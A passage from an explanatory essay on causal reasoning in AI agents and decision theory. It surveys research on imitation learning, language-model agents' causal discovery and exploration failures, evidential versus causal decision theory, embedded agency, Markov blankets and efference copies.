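This is closely related to the error with the two doors. Ortega and colleagues point out that specifying a goal is itself an action, and that a model that treats the goal as an observation draws false conclusions about hidden facts. In the gambling case, asking for a good result doesn't make the gamble more likely to win.

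Paster and colleagues proved that this method reliably reaches a goal only if knowing that someone in the records reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to their actions. This condition always holds in a game without chance, where repeating the winner's moves wins again. Most standard tests at the time had little or no randomness, which hid the problem.

Their solution sorts the records into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help a second network predict the environment's next state. The groups then reflect how people acted rather than how lucky they were, and the system aims for a high *average* reward within a group. In a full version of the gambling task, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while the new method reached the maximum of 1. The new method also did better at the number puzzle 2048 (0.81 versus 0.57) and at Connect Four against an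 opponent that played partly at random (0.99 versus 0.80).

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

These failures don't necessarily mean that a system trained only on records can never act on causes. Pearl has argued for something like that limit, on the grounds that a system which only fits observed data stays at the lowest level of his hierarchy, but records may contain other people's interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, observe that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

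Researchers trained a network to imitate an expert who faced a new causal graph of five variables, A to E, in every round. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. D never affected E during training, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself on graphs where D had the strongest influence on E.

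The network experimented, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered each round. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

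This doesn't conflict with the example of the two doors, because the actions of Lampinen's expert carried no hidden information for the network to misread. The expert began each round knowing no more about the graph than the network did, and everything it later relied on was in the record of its experiments. The network did have to experiment when tested, because observing alone wasn't enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features, but Chinchilla could solve new problems about the third when the examples included explanations or reasoning. They caution that their causal graphs were small and that learning by acting is often much more effective than learning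 passively.

### What language-model agents could do by 2026

Later agents have faced harder versions of this test. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put them in a simulated laboratory with crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and a resonance frequency. Each task had a randomly generated causal graph, so an agent couldn't recall the answer from its training text. The agent read earlier measurements, adjusted one crystal's properties, and then had to predict another crystal's frequency and state the graph.

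With six variables and only the earlier measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time. But its graphs scored only 0.47 on a scale where 1 means it found every arrow and added no false ones. When it could also experiment, its graph score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

An agent can predict the frequency with a poor graph because the frequency depends directly on a few properties the agent can see. It doesn't have to know how those properties affect one another. An agent that wanted to *raise* the frequency by heating the crystal would need to know that too, since heating might change other properties that lower the frequency.

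In the evidence published by mid-2026, a leading agent could choose experiments and recover most of a small causal graph, but it made frequent mistakes. With seven variables, even GPT-5.2's predictions were correct only 64% of the time. Agents typically left about half of their permitted experiments unused, and when they failed, their final theory often contradicted measurements they had already made. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, succeeded on 48% of four-variable problems, and on 60% when it had to check its theory against its own data before answering. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer agents may well do better.

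Many people ask language models directly what causes what. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues against this because the answer may come from associations in text rather than from the data. It proposes letting agents inspect data and explain methods, but leaving formal algorithms and human experts to determine which variables cause which.

Agents may also fail to use what they know. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked the 27-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2 to choose among buttons with unknown payoffs. They told it to use a standard rule that favours buttons with high average payoffs but gives extra credit to rarely tried ones. Gemma worked out the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

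*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) found a similar problem in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small maze. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Reasoning before acting cut the estimated average value it lost by acting against its apparent beliefs from 0.47 to 0.27. But its position in the maze became harder to read from its internal activity after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer internal representation of where it was.

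### Do agents still treat their own actions as evidence?

The smallest version of Gemma 2 behaved much like the deluded player of slot machines. Schmied and colleagues gave it histories of random button presses in which one button appeared many times for no good reason. The model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button gave poor rewards. The largest version did so only 14% of the time. A habit of repeating text would produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that the small model drew a conclusion from the presses.

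A model's past errors can also lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted wrong answers into a model's earlier steps in a long task. With more errors inserted, the model did worse at step 100. A predictor of human text should behave this way, since a writer who has made many mistakes is probably careless and will make more. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

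Reasoning doesn't protect every model. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models that had read a faulty draft and correctly judged it to be wrong. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without the draft, but gpt-oss-20b still did much worse. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that being good at a problem doesn't reliably protect a model either. GPT-4.1's success on a problem without earlier errors was only weakly correlated with its success after two wrong answers (0.13), while the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.73.

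### What training on its own actions changes

Most language-model agents now also go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model acts and becomes more likely to repeat actions that are rewarded. In the two-door example, this removes the source of the error, because the new data show the effects of the model's own uninformed choices rather than reflecting the expert's knowledge. Training a driving network on its own driving would likewise penalise it for waiting for the brake light before braking.

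*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that language agents trained on expert demonstrations never see what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Small errors then lead them into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where they make more errors.

Schmied and colleagues measured the effect of training the smallest Gemma 2 model with rewards for its own reasoning and choices. When the history contained up to ten repetitions of a button, the share of choices that copied the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high with longer runs of repetition. The model also tried more of the buttons, but still too few. Training helped most when the researchers added a reward for pressing an untried button, which raised the share of buttons the model explored from about 50% to 70%.

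Imitation worked too, when the expert was the standard rule for choosing buttons. After training on the rule's choices, the model did about as well as the rule. This fits the argument about the two doors, because the rule uses only the payoffs so far, which are also available to the model.

In practice, developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, found that a search agent had to imitate examples first, because without them it produced nothing well-formed enough to grade during reinforcement learning. Imitation taught it the form of the task, but a model that only copies good examples doesn't learn why they were good or what to do when a situation matches none of them.

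## Is a person's own choice just one more piece of evidence?

The model that opened the left-hand door went wrong because it treated its own guess as the choice of an expert who knew where the prize was. People's choices can be evidence too. If a colleague leaves with an umbrella, we can infer that she has heard a forecast of rain. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over whether people deciding what to do should take into account what their own choices would be evidence of.

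### Two formulas

*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what it would indicate. If u(o) is the value of outcome o, the value of action a is

V(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) u(o).

*Causal decision theory* judges an action by what it would bring about:

U(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) u(o).

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which the two theories agree. A student values passing an exam at 5 if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, and failing it at −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. She thinks studying would raise her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Her choice is evidence about the result because it affects the result, so both theories tell her to study, even though she'd rather not have studied whether she passes or fails.

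Some causal theorists write their formula without do(a) and ask what *would* happen if the agent acted. The textbook uses an example to show how this differs from supposing that something is in fact true. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped it from using them, but if it *had had* them, Hitler would probably have used them. The evidential formula relies on the first kind of supposing and the causal formula on the second.

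### The smoking lesion

The theories come apart in an invented case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but 20% of people have a lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Of the people with the lesion, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a group of 100, then, 16 of the 20 people with the lesion smoke, and so do 16 of the 80 without it:

P(lesion | smoke) = 16/32 = 0.5, but P(lesion | not smoke) = 4/68 ≈ 0.06.

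Suppose the lesion always leads to cancer and nothing else does, the pleasure of smoking has a value of 1, and cancer has a value of −10. Under the evidential formula, smoking has a value of 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4 and not smoking about −0.6, so a person should abstain. Under the causal formula, the chance of having the lesion is 20% whether or not the person smokes. Smoking then has a value of 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1 and not smoking −2, so a person who enjoys smoking should smoke.

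Most people find the causal answer obvious here. Someone who abstains to avoid the lesion gives up a pleasure without changing their chance of having the lesion, just as the fisherman who glues his barometer needle to "fair" doesn't change the weather.

The tobacco industry once promoted a similar story, in which a gene explained the link between smoking and cancer. The companies presumably expected people who believed it to keep smoking, but by the evidential calculation, those people should still have quit.

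### Newcomb's problem

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle that favors the opposite answer. A clear box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. The night before, a predictor scanned her brain and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would leave the clear one. Its past predictions have nearly always been right.

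If the player thinks the prediction is 95% likely to be correct, the evidential formula gives

- opaque box alone: 0.95 × 1,000,000 = £950,000;
- both boxes: 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,001,000 = £51,000.

The predictor doesn't even have to be good. One box comes out ahead whenever its accuracy is above 50.05%.

The causal formula treats the contents of the opaque box as already settled. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking only that box is worth £1,000,000p, and taking both boxes is worth £1,000 more, whatever p is.

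One-boxers point out that nearly all of them leave with a million, while most two-boxers leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. They also imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the player to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty.

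Evidential decision theory can also recommend paying to avoid information, an odd consequence that the philosopher Brian Skyrms noted in 1982. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the player what is in the opaque box unless she pays £100,000. If she refuses, she will see inside and take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects only £51,000. If she pays and takes one box, she expects £850,000, so the theory recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss the suspicion behind such objections, that people who follow the theory manage the news they receive instead of the outcome.

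Causal decision theory also requires people to consider what their choices indicate. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death has an appointment with him. Suppose Death has already predicted, almost infallibly, where the man will be. Whichever city he leans towards, he should expect Death there, so the other city looks safer. Because he uses his inclination as evidence about where Death is, the causal formula gives him no choice that he can settle on.

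### Someone who already knows her own mind

Many defenders of evidential decision theory keep the formula but reject the calculation about the lesion. Their argument, called the *tickle defence*, is that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), which a person can notice before she decides.

The numbers show how it works. Suppose the lesion gives most of those who have it a craving, and that 90% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 10% of people without it, whether or not they have the lesion. In a population of 2,000, the earlier figures would then break down like this:

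| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 315 of 495 (64%) | 35 of 55 (64%) |
| No craving | 5 of 145 (3%) | 45 of 1,305 (3%) |
| Everyone | 320 of 640 (50%) | 80 of 1,360 (6%) |

A woman who feels the craving has a 64% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes, so her choice gives no further evidence about it. Smoking is now worth 1 − 6.4 = −5.4 to her and abstaining is worth −6.4, so by the evidential formula she should smoke. The calculation resembles the one that grouped the kidney patients by stone size, except that she learns her own group by introspection.

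Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, reports that even David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, thought this defence worked for any fully rational agent, if being rational includes knowing one's own mind. Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who don't know their own minds. If the lesion made someone reach for cigarettes without a craving she could notice, she could rely only on the bottom row.

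Whether the defence applies to Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If it relies only on an inclination that the player can also feel, then once she notices it, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and even the evidential formula favours taking both boxes. If the predictor is also right about people who act against their inclinations, her choice is still evidence. Price thinks a realistic predictor would fail badly with people who chose at random.

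### Christiano's argument that the two theories agree

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has extended the idea behind the tickle defence to decisions in general. He imagines a causal graph that includes the agent, with everything she has seen, everything she wants and how she decides. In this graph, X is her decision, Y is the outcome and Z is all the inputs to the decision. He thinks an evidential agent should ask how good the outcome would be given "I choose x after receiving inputs z", and not just given "I choose x".

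A common cause of the decision and the outcome, such as the lesion, can influence the decision only through one of its inputs. If the agent holds all the inputs fixed, that route is blocked, and the only remaining connection between X and Y is the effect of the decision. So

P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z),

and the evidential agent chooses as a causal agent would.

Nobody can list everything that influences a decision. Christiano suggests that causal reasoning serves as a shortcut. An agent who leaves all the causes of her decision out of her model should get the same answer as if she had held them fixed, without having to model her own brain. On this view, even someone who cares only about correlations has a reason to think in terms of causes.

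The argument has two conditions:

1. The agent's beliefs must fit the causal graph, so that she treats two things as independent wherever the graph implies that they are.
2. She must evaluate each action given all the inputs to her decision.

The model that guessed between two doors violated the second condition. Choosing the left door without knowing anything about where the prize is provides no evidence of its location, so evidential decision theory doesn't require the model's mistake.

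The first condition can also fail, as Christiano shows with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on decision theory. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, work out the same sum at the same moment. Someone who knows exactly how both are built, but hasn't done the sum, still expects them to show the same answer. No signal has time to travel between them, so their answers are independent in a graph of physical causes once she knows how each is built. To make the graph fit her beliefs, she has to add the correct answer to the sum as a common cause.

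A person who thinks much as the agent does is like the second calculator. Suppose two prisoners each face one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Under the evidential formula, the expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for staying silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years for confessing, so each should stay silent. Under the causal formula, each should confess, because confessing saves one year if the other stays silent and three if the other confesses. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't settle disagreements about near-copies and predictors, which are over whether the graph should include a fact about what a way of thinking leads to, as well as physical causes.

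### What critics said in reply

One objection is that a graph of statistical relations isn't a causal graph. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences, so an agent whose beliefs are only about correlations can't tell them apart. Christiano answered that she can tell them apart once her decision is part of the graph. If her decision affects A, it is correlated with C in decision → A → B → C but not in decision → A ← B ← C.

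This is a good answer for an agent who already knows how her decisions correlate with everything else, but it doesn't explain how she found out. If she has never acted on A, her records may fit both graphs equally well, and she needs an experiment or some causal knowledge to choose between them. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, makes the related complaint that the difference between the two theories disappears if evidential theorists may justify their probabilities in any way they like. He accepts that they can handle the lesion by holding confounders fixed, but argues that this fails in ordinary situations where the best act is one that won't influence the desired outcome.

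Critics also pointed out that people can't observe all the inputs to their decisions. Christiano had acknowledged this and relied on the shortcut. But a woman who can't tell whether she has the craving does learn something from her choice, because she can use only the bottom row of the table. The shortcut gives the answer she would reach if she knew her inputs, and it isn't clear why she should follow that answer when she doesn't know them.

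She could reason that smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the craving, so she doesn't need to know if she has it. The same sensible-sounding argument supports taking both boxes, because the imaginary friend would recommend that whatever was inside. An evidential theorist who accepts the argument for cravings has to explain why it fails for boxes.

The third objection is about actions the agent never takes. The probability of y given a is P(y and a) divided by P(a), which is undefined if P(a) is zero. Christiano's second condition makes this more likely. If the inputs include everything that determines the decision, only one action is possible given those inputs, and the evidential formula can't compare it with anything. If everyone with the craving smoked, the table would have no figure for those with the craving who abstained. A causal graph would still supply one, as it did for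 the fisherman who pushed his needle down on a fine morning.

Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, himself calls this an important argument for causal decision theory. A common reply is to add a little noise by supposing that one person in a thousand with the craving abstains by accident. On average, 64% of those who abstain by accident will have the lesion, however rare the accidents become, so one can use that figure for people who never abstain.

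In Newcomb's problem, though, the answer depends on the kind of noise, so choosing the noise already means deciding which kind of dependence matters. Suppose a determined one-boxer very rarely grabs both boxes because of a random twitch. If the predictor can't foresee twitches, the million is there when she twitches, so taking both boxes looks better. If it can foresee them, the opaque box is empty when she twitches, so taking one looks better. An unforeseeable twitch gives the causal answer because it works like the coin the fisherman tossed to choose a bay.

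In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment takes a position between causal and evidential decision theory. He thinks Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory and other cases support the evidential one. On his view, an agent should use evidential decision theory when she assumes that facts outside her influence determine what she does.

### Causes as the correlations that a decision-maker needs

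If causal reasoning is a shortcut for finding the right correlations, one might go further and say that causal relations are just those correlations. The idea goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. His *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929, describes the past as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions. For someone deciding, he wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Price takes this to mean that agents treat a free action as independent of everything except its effects.

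According to *Epilogue*, a chapter on Ramsey's pragmatism, Ramsey described his theory as a psychological analysis of causal judgement. Price turns it into an account of meaning, on which "A causes B" means that an agent with expert judgement, deciding whether to do A, would treat doing it as evidence for B. Causal knowledge is then advice about evidence in a convenient form, just as "dangerous" is a quicker warning about something in the bushes than "a large, hungry carnivore with sharp claws".

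Price's test for whether a correlation should guide a choice is to assign people to the options at random and see whether the correlation remains. If a coin toss decided who smoked, smokers and non-smokers would have the lesion equally often, so smoking doesn't cause the lesion and the evidential agent may smoke. If people who took one box because of a coin toss still got rich, Price would say that the choice affects what is in the box, even though the predictor filled it the night before. Causal decision theory would then also recommend taking one box.

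Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, defend calling that causation, strange as it sounds, with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man has found for months that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying it. Dummett called the connection "quasi-causation" in 1954, and by 1964 he was willing to call it backwards causation. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence per click. This turns the example into a Newcomb problem, because the envelope is already sealed and saying nothing saves tuppence whatever is inside.

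Price and Liu think a causal theorist who objects faces a dilemma. If she defines causation without mentioning rational choice, for instance by requiring causes to come before their effects, she has to explain why a rational person should always respect that requirement, even when ignoring it reliably makes people richer. If she instead defines causes as whatever it is rational to act on, she can't use causal facts to settle what is rational in a disputed case. Price and Liu raise this problem against Cartwright's argument that effective strategies depend on causal laws, since the two sides here disagree about which strategy is effective.

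A two-boxer can reply that the man would have had no bill that morning even if he had kept quiet. Price and Liu answer that this assumes the causal facts in dispute. Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", and this exchange shows that appealing to the word "cause" can't settle it, though it doesn't prove that one-boxers are right.

In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes ties causes to evidence without making them depend on anyone's point of view. She claims that A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in *proper deliberation*, would be good evidence of B. Proper deliberation requires that the decision be good evidence that the agent will do what she has decided, and that the agent's other evidence leave open both what she will decide and whether B is the case.

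Her main example is Tamsin, who usually takes an umbrella when she sees rain. Her decision to take one is evidence of rain, but umbrellas don't cause rain. Fernandes explains why the account doesn't imply that they do. If Tamsin has seen the rain, she already knows it is raining, so she can't properly decide to take the umbrella in order to make it rain. If she hasn't looked outside, her decision isn't reliably connected with the weather, and a housemate who watched her would learn nothing about it either. Either way, the correlation is of no use to her. Taking the umbrella in order to stay dry is different, because deciding to take it is good evidence that she will stay dry.

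Fernandes also uses this to explain why causes come before effects. People remember the past but have nothing like memories of the future, so they deliberate before they decide, not afterwards. A decision's correlations with the past, unlike those with the future, normally pass through what the agent already wants, believes or has seen.

Lewis's objection about self-knowledge applies here too. Fernandes replies that a craving can be part of a person's evidence even if she hasn't noticed it or doesn't realise what it indicates. But if evidence included everything in a person's head that bears on her decision, it might settle what she was going to do, and then no deliberation would be proper. Fernandes answers that people can reflect on their desires, so a desire that reveals something about the past often doesn't settle the choice. She sets Newcomb's problem aside as unrealistic and adds that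 it may well involve backwards causation.

On accounts like these, an agent can act on a correlation if it holds between her own decision and the outcome, given what she knew when she decided. The fisherman's records contain no such correlation for pushing the needle, because he didn't choose any of the readings. Even if we change what "cause" means, he still has to experiment or learn how barometers work.

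An agent's own decisions aren't always enough either. To predict what will happen when somebody else unplugs a lamp or a storm cuts the power, she has to know what would follow from changes she doesn't make. Fernandes covers these cases by asking what a decision *would* be evidence for if some agent, real or imaginary, could make it. Someone who knew the answer for every variable would have a causal model, even if she didn't call it one.

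## Where does an agent end and its environment begin?

When the fisherman pushes his barometer's needle, the causal graph contains the pressure, the reading and the storm, but not the fisherman. His push counts as an intervention because it comes from outside the graph. But his push had physical causes too. Perhaps his daughter had asked how barometers work. In a larger graph that included his brain, arrows would run from her question to his push, and the push would be an ordinary event inside the graph. Calling something an intervention therefore presupposes a division between what sets a variable and what responds, and nothing in physics marks where that division lies.

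### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain the problem. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen. He can therefore treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that work best. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she wants to change. She has no controller, her choice is just another fact about that world, and her head is too small to hold a full model of it.

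Most theories of rational agents treat the agent as separate from its environment. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. So if AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among those it considers, and as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the usual guarantees about how well it learns no longer apply.

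Emmy can get into trouble even with an easy choice, such as whether to take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If she knows she will take the $10, the probability of any result given that she takes the $5 is 0/0, which is the difficulty that evidential decision theory has with actions an agent never takes. Demski and Garrabrant show that reasoning by logical proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose a program looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 if it doesn't. Now consider this sentence:

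*If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing.*

If the program found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the program wouldn't have taken the $10. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a sentence is provable if we can prove that a proof of it would make it true. So, given enough time, the program will find the proof and take the $5.

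A causal model avoids this mistake by representing the choice as an intervention, do(take the $10). But to use one, Emmy must know which part of the world is her choice. Suppose she is one of the two prisoners from the earlier example, and the other is an exact copy of her. If her choice includes only her own decision, confessing always shortens her sentence. If it includes both prisoners' decisions, she should stay silent, because they get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess.

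### Letting statistics draw the line

One proposal is to use correlations to locate the boundary between agent and environment. A *Markov blanket* around a group of variables is a set of other variables that, once known, make the group independent of everything outside the blanket. In a causal graph, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

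*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, Gloria, phones if she hears it. The Markov blanket around "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about movement from Gloria's call. The surge belongs in the blanket because it could also have set off the alarm. If the alarm rang and there was no surge, something probably moved.

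We can draw a blanket around the fisherman's thoughts in the same way:

weather → what he sees → what he thinks → what he does → where the boat is

The weather also affects the boat directly, so a second arrow runs from the weather to the boat. The Markov blanket around his thoughts consists of what he sees and does. If his daughter knows that he saw a low reading and stayed in harbour, she learns nothing more about what he was thinking by hearing that a storm came.

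In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), the neuroscientist Karl Friston divides this blanket into *sensory* variables, which something outside directly affects, and *active* variables, which nothing outside directly affects. What the fisherman sees is sensory, and what he does is active. Friston's free energy principle is roughly that living things survive by keeping what they sense close to what they expect. He and others have used Markov blankets to define where a living thing ends.

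In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that pushed and pulled on their near neighbours. When the soup had settled, he labelled the eight most closely connected particles as the inside and worked out their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the inside ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the forces worked only at short range. They add that Friston counted only the electrochemical forces between particles as connections, and that a different threshold for counting something as a connection would have changed the result.

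### How a doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient

Their main objection uses the knee-jerk reflex. Nerve cells in the spine make the leg kick, and they fire either because the patient's brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. Suppose each happens 10% of the time, independently, and either is enough to make the cells fire. The cells then fire 19% of the time, and when they do, the chance that the patient sent a command is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. That chance falls back to 10% if we also learn that the doctor used the hammer, and rises to 100% if we learn that she didn't.

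The hammer is therefore in the blanket around the patient's command, for the same reason that the power surge is in the blanket around movement. By Friston's rule, the hammer is even one of the patient's sensory states, although it is in a doctor's hand and isn't part of the patient or the patient's senses.

The boundary depends on how much detail the modeller includes. The hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal to the spine, and adding the tendon to the graph moves the hammer out of the blanket. The modeller could always add a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a Markov blanket is part of a model, like the contour lines on a map, and that treating it as a real boundary in the world requires further philosophical assumptions.

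The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a physical barrier is a statistical one. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of water that seeps through a membrane until its concentration is equal on both sides. The membrane still separates the two sides, but they have become correlated.

Agents also move, and where they go depends on what they sense. If a model's variables are places at particular times, no fixed set of them follows a mouse that might run left or right. Variables such as "the temperature of the mouse's skin" would follow it, but choosing them requires already having decided what counts as the mouse. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes algorithms that look for blankets that change over time, so movement may make this approach harder without ruling it out.

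Some philosophers and scientists accept much of this criticism and still find blankets useful. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think there is a continuum between treating a blanket as a modelling tool and treating it as something real. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, welcomes the fact that living things have several blankets, which can change, because he thinks minds can extend into bodies and tools. Even if he is right about minds, his view doesn't identify a unique boundary between Emmy and everything else.

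### Measuring how much gets through

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, began a series of essays on the edges of living systems with *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022). His examples include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the world into four parts: the *viscera* (the inside of the system), a passive boundary that the environment mainly controls, an active boundary that the viscera mainly control, and the environment. Influence flows in through the passive boundary and out through the active one.

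Critch allows the separation to be imperfect and measures two kinds of leak, both in bits. *Infiltration* is how much information the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next inner state and action, once you know its present inner state, perceptions and actions. Suppose somebody tosses a coin each night to decide whether to put a tasteless drug in the fisherman's tea. With the drug he stays in bed, and without it he sails. The coin determines what he does without changing what he perceives, so infiltration is 1 bit. *Exfiltration* is information that passes from the system's inner state to the environment without going through its actions. The brain scan in Newcomb's problem is an example, since the predictor learns about the player's inclinations before she acts.

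This handles the hammer better, because Critch's arrows run from one moment to the next. The hammer can stay in the environment and affect the spine through the tendon, which is part of the passive boundary. If it somehow affected the spine directly, that would count as a leak. But somebody has to propose a division before anyone can measure how much it leaks, and many divisions could do well, including one around a sealed vacuum flask, which lets very little in or out but isn't an agent.

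Critch's definition therefore also requires the boundary and viscera together to make decisions that keep this arrangement going. This requirement concerns what the system does rather than what is correlated with what, and it separates living systems from flasks. A single-celled paramecium meets it, and can even decide to open its membrane and exchange DNA with another paramecium without destroying the boundary in the longer run.

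### What an animal has to know about its own movements

An agent might have a boundary without knowing anything about it. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch but represents neither. But an animal with moving eyes needs at least a little information about itself to tell whether it looked to one side or the world moved, because either could make the whole image slide across its eyes.

Many animals solve this by sending a copy of each motor command to the parts of the brain that deal with vision. Suppose the eye turns by *e* degrees and the scene moves by *w* degrees, both counted as positive to the right. The image then shifts by *w* − *e*. If the brain adds the size of the turn it commanded, *c*, its estimate of how far the scene moved is

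ŵ = (w − e) + c.

When the eye obeys the command, *c* equals *e* and the estimate is correct. The other cases show what happens when it doesn't:

| The scene is still, and ... | Command | Eye turns | Image shifts | Scene seems to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person looks right | 10° | 10° | −10° | 0° |
| a finger pushes the eye to the right | 0° | 10° | −10° | −10° (left) |
| a person with a paralysed eye tries to look right | 10° | 0° | 0° | 10° (right) |

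Hermann von Helmholtz described both illusions in the nineteenth century. Anyone can produce the first by pressing gently on the outer corner of an eyelid. Real brains don't do the sum this exactly, but their errors go in the expected directions.

In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt tested the idea on a hoverfly in a striped drum. When they rotated the drum, the fly turned with the stripes. When the fly turned by itself, the stripes slid across its eyes as they would in a moving drum, but it carried on with its turn. The researchers then twisted its head 180 degrees and fixed it there, so that its left and right eyes changed places. After that, the fly spun in circles whenever it began to turn. The formula explains the spinning, because a 10-degree turn to the right now shifts the image by +10 instead of −10, and adding the copy gives +20. The drum seems to be moving right, so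 the fly follows it by turning further right.

The copy is a very small self-model. It represents a command and, together with the wiring that uses it, the command's expected effect on the image. This causal relation lets the animal separate changes it caused from other changes. A model needs to make the same separation to avoid treating its own guess as an expert's choice. But the paralysed eye shows that the copy doesn't represent whether the eye actually turned. The copy also has no information about why the animal looked that way or what else it could have done. Nor could the twisted fly correct the relation, despite plenty of visual evidence that something was wrong.

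Whether an agent needs more than this depends on what its actions can change. The fisherman can ignore his own workings while he compares two bays. But if he is deciding whether to drink whisky before sailing, his choice can change his ability to steer, so he needs to know how whisky affects it. Before rebuilding parts of her own mind, Emmy would have to predict what the new parts would do. She still couldn't have a complete model of herself, because she would have to store it in her mind, which is only part of what the model describes.

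### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues identify agents by experiment instead of by drawing a boundary around them. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as one chosen for the job, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

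0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

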